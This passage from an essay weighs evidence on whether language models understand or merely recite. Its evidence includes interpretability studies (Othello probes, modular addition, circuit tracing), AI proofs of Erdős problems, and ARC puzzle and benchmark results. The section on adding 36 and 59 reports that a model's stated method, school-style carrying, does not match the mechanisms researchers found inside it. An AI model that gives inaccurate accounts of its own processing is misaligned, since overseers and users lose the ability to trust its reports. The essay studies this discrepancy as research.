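- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. The model has one internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the text names it or calls it the orange bridge in San Francisco.
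- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things as they happen to be. The model links the bridge to San Francisco, or keeps track of a situation as it changes.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that generates them, so that the model no longer needs to store each one.

The bridge example is real and comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. A model can encode more features than a layer has units by spreading each feature over many units, which makes a single unit hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to separate the overlapping features. One feature responded to the bridge in different languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present.

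When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, but this false answer doesn't suggest that the model understands what a bridge is. Because the edit pushed the activations far beyond their normal range, it is also weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature than a small change with a predictable effect would be. Researchers also disagree about how reliably the second network finds the features that a model actually uses.

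### A board that the model never saw

The best-known evidence that a model can track a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

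In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model on records of games. It received only the moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", not the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error, even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had excluded from its training data. Excluding that opening removed a quarter of all possible games, so the model couldn't have been repeating games it had memorised.

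The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Simple probes for "black" and "white" did badly, but more complex ones were wrong only 1.7% of the time. That result was open to doubt because a complex probe might be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda's team then found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The model had therefore encoded the board in a form that simple probes could read.

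Both teams also edited the board inside the model. The opening position shows what such an edit should do. White has discs on D4 and E5, and black has discs on D5 and E4. Black, who moves first, can play C4, D3, E6 or F5. Now suppose the disc on D4 were black:

| Possible move for black | D4 is white | D4 is black |
|---|---|---|
| C4 or D3 | Legal | Illegal: no white disc to trap |
| E6 or F5 | Legal | Legal |
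| F6 | Illegal | Legal: traps E5 between F6 and D4 |

If the model uses its internal board, editing D4 should change its predictions in just this way, even though the list of moves in its context stays the same. In the experiments, the model started predicting moves that were legal only on the edited board. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the information and that changing one square has the right effects elsewhere.

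Later work, which Millière and Buckner describe, suggests that the model works out the board by combining many local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than by using a single compact procedure. One rule updates certain squares only when a player has moved to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Nanda's team found that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares remain empty. There is no evidence that the model uses the board to try out future moves before choosing one.

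Success with Othello also doesn't show that a model can keep track of what happens in a shop. Othello has 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information, while a refund agent has to deal with missing parcels and customers who misremember dates. The experiment refutes the claim that predicting the next token can never lead a network to represent the situation behind the text, but whether a particular model represents a particular situation has to be tested separately.

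### From an addition table to an algorithm

Nanda's team also studied how a very small transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again from 0 when a sum reaches 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13.

There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the model at first memorised the ones in its training data. It got those right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined its weights and found that it had learned the following procedure, which Beckmann and Queloz explain in detail:

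1. It turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a clock face.
2. It adds the angles with standard formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when turning back by c leads to the starting point:

score = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

4. It repeats this on several clocks that run at different speeds, k, and adds up the scores.

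The several clocks are necessary because one clock can't separate similar answers well. The table gives the scores for 55 + 71 on two clocks, with speeds chosen for illustration:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The slow clock barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 30, but together they clearly favour 13. The trained model used five speeds.

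The researchers tested this explanation by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the general procedure was already developing while the model still seemed only to be memorising. The shift from memorising to the general procedure also depended on a training penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions over stored answers. Once the procedure worked, the penalty gradually removed the memorised answers.

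This is an unusually clear case for someone worried about look-up tables, because the network began with something like a table and ended with a method that works for pairs it has never seen. Beckmann and Queloz count it as principled understanding. A sceptic could reply that, like the spreadsheet formula for refunds, the network can do only one thing, and can't say what addition is for or notice that a question makes no sense. Beckmann and Queloz accept a related limit. They call such understanding "crystallized" because it stays fixed after training, and they treat the ability to find a new principle while solving a problem as separate.

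### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers have found comparable mechanisms in commercial language models, though in less detail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could reach the answer, Austin, by combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between the names of the two cities.

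The researchers found features for Texas that became active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so the model must have used the state to find the capital rather than relying on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

But the tracing also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model both combined the facts through Texas and used an association. This may help explain why models combine some pairs of facts without writing out intermediate steps but fail with others, since newly learned facts have had less chance to form either kind of link.

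This kind of tracing is approximate. The researchers build a simplified copy of the model that is easier to interpret, then check their conclusions by intervening on the original. They said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published examples therefore show what can happen inside a model, but not how often it happens.

### Adding 36 and 59

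Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, several mechanisms work at the same time. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A further mechanism directly supports 95 as the last two digits.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The model presumably learned this explanation from texts that teach arithmetic, and learned the mechanisms it actually used separately, because they helped it predict answers.

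The mismatch is a reason to distrust the model's account of its own processing. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand addition. The explanation gives a good reason to believe the answer is 95, and someone asking for homework help would want that method, not a description of activations. People can't report how their brains retrieve "15" for 6 + 9 either, but a person who describes carrying the 1 has usually just done it.

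### Impossible streets and the wrong law of gravity

In other cases, a model predicts well without having learned the structure that would explain its success. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, Keyon Vafa and others (2024) trained a model on taxi routes in New York. It predicted the next turn of a route very well, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained streets that couldn't exist.

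The researchers could do this without reading any activations. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes, facing the same way and heading for the same place, they have the same legal ways to continue. A model that allows a turn after one route but forbids it after the other isn't treating the corner as one place. Many such inconsistencies can stay hidden as long as taxis follow typical routes. The model did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

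Vafa and others (2025) ran a related test with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on the orbits of simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions accurately. On Newton's theory, the orbits follow from a simple law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the model further to predict the forces, then looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula they found wasn't Newton's, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used.

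This is close to the contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, except that nobody wrote the model's method. The model didn't need Newton's law to do well at its original task, since astronomers could predict orbits from Kepler's descriptions of their shape before Newton explained them. It may therefore have learned something general, but the test shows that it had not learned the law in a form it could easily apply to a new question. Someone who understood why the planets move as they do should be able to apply the law in this way.

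The Othello, taxi and orbit models were all built for narrow tasks, so these results may not apply to commercial models. Together they make it hard to defend any general claim that accurate prediction must produce a model of the world, or that it can't, because the Othello network learned a representation of the board that it could use, while the taxi network learned a map that worked mainly on ordinary journeys.

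### Principles and shortcuts side by side

Beckmann and Queloz think a language model usually contains both good and bad methods for the same task. They call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run in parallel with little central control. Memorised answers, superficial associations and general procedures all add to the scores of possible next tokens, and the combined scores determine the output.

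Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument regardless of its content, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are and can override it. Given the premises that all apples are edible fruits and that all edible fruits are fruits, a model readily accepts that all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument with absurd premises. A probe or an intervention could therefore show that the logical mechanism exists without showing how often it determines the answer.

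People make similar mistakes. Millière and Buckner point out that we are also more willing to accept a bad argument if we believe its conclusion, and that models tend to be less confident on problems that take people longer. Relying on shortcuts therefore doesn't by itself show that a system lacks understanding. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can also notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They see little sign of this in the mechanisms researchers have found in models, though much of that evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models to check their own reasoning.

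Another study gives some support to the distinction between reciting and applying. Merullo and others (2025) measured how much small changes to different weights damaged a model's performance, averaged over many inputs. Some weights mattered for all kinds of inputs, and others for only a few. Removing the second group made the model much worse at reciting texts word for word and at answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

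So reciting and applying seem to depend partly on different weights. This is evidence against the claim that everything a model does is recitation, since the model could lose much of its ability to recite and still solve other problems. But most practical tasks need both. Without the weights used for reciting, an agent with the refund policy in its context might still follow the policy but might no longer know that a particular product is software.

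Beckmann and Queloz argue that the mix of mechanisms makes a model harder to trust, because even wide success doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Suppose researchers found a count of days inside the refund agent, changed it from 17 to 40 for one order, and saw the decision change from a refund to a refusal. This would show that the agent used the count for that order. To learn whether it usually does, they would have to repeat the edit on many orders, including some with unfamiliar limits and some from customers who plead, where a shortcut is most likely to determine the decision.

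## Do solutions to new problems rule out recitation?

Nobody outside the companies can examine the internal workings of the most capable commercial models. But there is an argument about recitation that needs only a model's answers:

1. A model can recite only what someone has already written.
2. Nobody had written this solution before the model produced it.
3. Therefore, the model did not recite it.

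The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest, since a calculator can also produce an answer that nobody has written.

A new answer may also be lucky or rest on a bad reason. Suppose the shop sells a board game with a scratch-off code for an app, and a customer returns one after using the code. The refund policy doesn't mention codes, but an agent refuses the return because using the code amounts to opening the software. That is a sensible answer that nobody wrote down. But the agent might decide the next ten such cases differently, or refuse any return that mentions a scratch.

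### An old problem in geometry

The best-known new result of 2026 answers a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? A row of 100 points gives 99 pairs, and a 10 × 10 grid gives 180. If you shrink the grid until a knight's move in chess is 1 unit long, you get 288. With larger grids and better choices of spacing, Erdős reached about

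n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra term must always shrink to zero, whatever the arrangement.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. The proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or use other software to search through proof strategies for it.

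Nine mathematicians, including Sawin and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a simplified version of the proof that they had verified. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the ingredients to earlier work. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, and the model used larger systems of a related kind. Mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of such systems to design codes and pack spheres. They had also counted the numbers the proof needs, but only within one fixed system. Letting the system grow without limit was a new step. The paper quotes a passage from the model's chain of thought suggesting that this growth may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

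The model can't have been repeating expert opinion, since most experts probably believed the conjecture. Its proof was also more complicated than necessary. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. Mathematicians have since built on the result, for instance in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026).

### Which results have outsiders verified?

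It can be hard to know whether a solution is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found published solutions that were missing from the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks these problems. Finding them was useful, but the solutions weren't new. The same mistake is unlikely with the unit distance problem because specialists had followed it closely for decades.

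Developers increasingly use Lean, a programming language for proofs, to check new results. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. The main results of 2026 differ in what anyone has checked:

| Result | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (May) | Nine mathematicians verified a version of the proof, and a later project formalised the result in Lean | How the model found it |
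| Ten further results from OpenAI (August) | Lean accepted the proofs, but none had been through peer review at the announcement | Whether each formal statement matches the problem, and how much the result matters |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (September) | Only the final answers count | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Two problems from Epoch AI's Erdős set (September) | Epoch AI ran the test and Lean accepted the proofs | What mathematicians will learn from the solutions |

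FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of research-level questions from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 98%. The question writers already knew the answers, so these questions are new in a different sense from open problems. A model could also guess an answer from a pattern in small cases and be right for the wrong reason. That is harder with a proof, which has to give sufficient reasons for its conclusion, however the model came to write it. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI funded the creation of Tiers 1 to 4, which is another reason to give more weight to problems that nobody had solved.

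### Two problems out of 68

A company that announces a solved problem doesn't have to say how many problems its model failed to solve. To measure how often models fail, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, favouring difficult and important ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

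In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others only once in three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, the chance of solving a particular problem in all six attempts would be about one in 7 million. The model could therefore solve certain problems reliably, and its successes weren't just luck over many attempts.

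The test may understate what the model can do, because the model had to write the proof in Lean as well as find it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relies on. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. But AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtain such results, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the same methods fail.

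### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who doubts that a model's written steps are a record of its reasoning, accepts that these results are real. His working hypothesis, which he described to Quanta Magazine, is that models perform "approximate retrieval". They combine pieces that resemble reasoning in their training text until they have a plausible solution, rather than looking up a whole one. A person or program can then verify the result. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The hypothesis would explain why models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where developers can check results automatically and use the checks in training.

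Verification can make a poor guesser look very good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. If one attempt succeeds and the proof checker Lean rejects the other 299, a reader sees only the correct proof.

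The unit distance proof seems to fit the hypothesis, since mathematicians could name a source for most of its ingredients. They had also moved similar techniques between fields before, so applying these to a new problem may have continued a familiar pattern.

But the same description fits most human mathematics. Alon and colleagues could have listed similar precedents for a human mathematician's proof, and mathematicians also try ideas that fail and check the ones that seem to work. Much of the difficulty is in choosing which ideas to combine. If a proof needs five ideas in the right order and there are 1,000 to choose from, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. A system can't try them all, so something must lead it to ideas that work together, including ideas that nobody has combined before. If that counts as retrieval, retrieval includes much of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

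The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts different results from those we would expect of a model that reasons. One prediction is that a model should depend heavily on having seen examples of each piece. Researchers could train a model on text that leaves out one technique, then define the technique in the prompt and see whether the model can use it. They could also change a problem so that a well-known argument fails at one step. A model relying on approximate retrieval should often produce the familiar argument anyway, while one that follows the reasoning should detect that the step no longer works.

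Human mathematicians would also struggle with the first test. Number theorists knew the number theory in the unit distance proof well, but specialists in geometry had not used it to solve the problem, and a definition alone would probably not have enabled them to. The second test should distinguish people more clearly from a system that only retrieves, although mathematicians also overlook broken steps in arguments they know well.

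### The right answer from the wrong rule

Abstract puzzles make it easier to compare an answer with the reason for it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule, and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

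In one puzzle, the solver must give the colour in the middle of the grid. The text version represents colours as digits. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that appear least often and choosing the second smallest of them. If the row is 2, 5, 8, the middle value and the second smallest are both 5. If it is 5, 2, 8, the middle value is 2, but the second smallest is still 5. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer to the test, but it depended on the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours.

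The table shows the results when the models had a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python programs. The people saw only images.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grid, from text | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Correct grid, from images | 29.2% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 73.0% |
| Intended rule, from images | 40.0% | 23.5% | 14.4% | Not comparable |
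| Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | 27% (text) | 27% (text) | 19% (text) | 7% (images) |

With text, o3 scored slightly higher than people but was about four times as likely to pair a correct answer with an unintended or wrong rule. With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' grasp of the rules with text and understate it with images.

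The comparison with people has weaknesses. People might also have looked for numerical patterns if they had seen rows of digits. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules that came with correct answers, and they had no human rules for incorrect answers. A model may not have used the rule it stated, though the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. Using an unintended rule is also different from reciting one, because Claude found a pattern in new examples and applied it to a new grid, even if the pattern was a poor guide to other grids.

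### The same rule in five ways

The models in that study date from 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 similar puzzles. The five models produced the correct grid for 63 to 89% of the puzzles. The researchers then asked each model to use the same rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
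- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from a finished grid

The models did all five correctly for only 21 to 58% of the puzzles, and for 1 to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made.

Some of this drop occurred because one mistake in the five tasks was enough to fail a puzzle. The researchers also mostly ran the models with little reasoning and didn't give people the five tasks. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program in only 21% of cases. The researchers emphasise this figure, but it is not surprising, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct rule. The more useful finding is that models made errors at all after writing a correct program, just as models have misapplied concepts they had correctly defined.

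*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability more directly by giving models ten new grids for every rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model tested, solved at least one of the ten for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. A test with one grid per puzzle can therefore give a model credit for a rule it can't apply consistently.

They also found that the model's internal activations were similar for puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles looked different. This suggests that the model had picked up something more general than the appearance of the grids. But the researchers didn't alter the activations to test whether the model used this information.

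### Does the model or the software deserve the credit?

In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to play unfamiliar games without instructions. It must discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it can't succeed by reciting a rule from the prompt. The organisation that runs it says people can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two very different best scores for the same model on the same day:

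| Harness | Best score | Score with reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | 35.2% |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that runs the model and passes it information about the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the context. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

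The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% using the same harness, so the difference is due to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar memory features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling 7.8% would give only about 23%, though the two tests may not have covered the same games. The features help a model keep what it has worked out, but they don't contain the rules of the games.

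The adapter may give a fairer comparison with people, who don't normally lose their train of thought after every move. With it, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. The standard score is more useful for judging whether the model can decide for itself what to remember. In either harness, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that the model has general intelligence.

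With proofs, the outside software can do more than store information. In Epoch AI's test, the model could run Lean and a computer algebra system, write programs, delegate work to copies of itself, and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Lean doesn't supply the ideas for a proof, but its error messages can show a model which step to change. Lean would deserve much of the credit if the model made thousands of nearly blind changes until one passed, but the model would deserve most of it if it found the main argument early and used Lean to correct details. Epoch AI has published transcripts for some of its attempts, so other researchers can check which happened in those. They could also rerun the test, letting the model use Lean only once, at the end.

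The unit distance proof is stronger evidence of what the model can do alone. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the idea that Lean had helped, telling Quanta Magazine that people don't use Lean when they reason. But OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so producing this proof in one shot doesn't mean that the model would solve the next problem at the first attempt.

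### Has AI reached human-level general intelligence?

Early in 2026, a commentary in *Nature* argued that language models already have general intelligence at a human level. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the commentary's definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means strong performance in them, "not merely superficial engagement". The commentary's standard is what we accept as intelligence in people, who also make mistakes and have gaps in their knowledge.

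Salvaggio objects that passing a law exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law, and that saying it does know the law adds a claim about what produced the behaviour. He also thinks the argument is circular, because engineers design language models to produce text that looks like a thinking person wrote it, so we can't then use that resemblance as evidence of thought. In his view, the apparent insight comes from the user's prompt and from the reader who interprets the reply.

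The circularity objection is reasonable when the test is whether people find a text convincing. It is much weaker for mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects a proof that merely looks right. Salvaggio makes a similar allowance for programming, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His account of where the insight comes from also fits the unit distance proof badly, though he wrote before it appeared. The idea of using ever larger number systems was not in Erdős's question, and the mathematicians who read the proof found the idea in it rather than supplying it themselves.

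The commentary's definition has the opposite problem. It requires more than superficial engagement, and good performance doesn't always show that. On the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 matched people's accuracy but relied on accidental features of the examples more often than people did. Melanie Mitchell, who worked on that study, told Quanta Magazine that we want the right answer for the right reason so that we can trust these systems, including where nobody can easily verify the result. A refund agent often works in such conditions, since Lean can't check whether it was fair to refuse the customer who had used the code in her board game.
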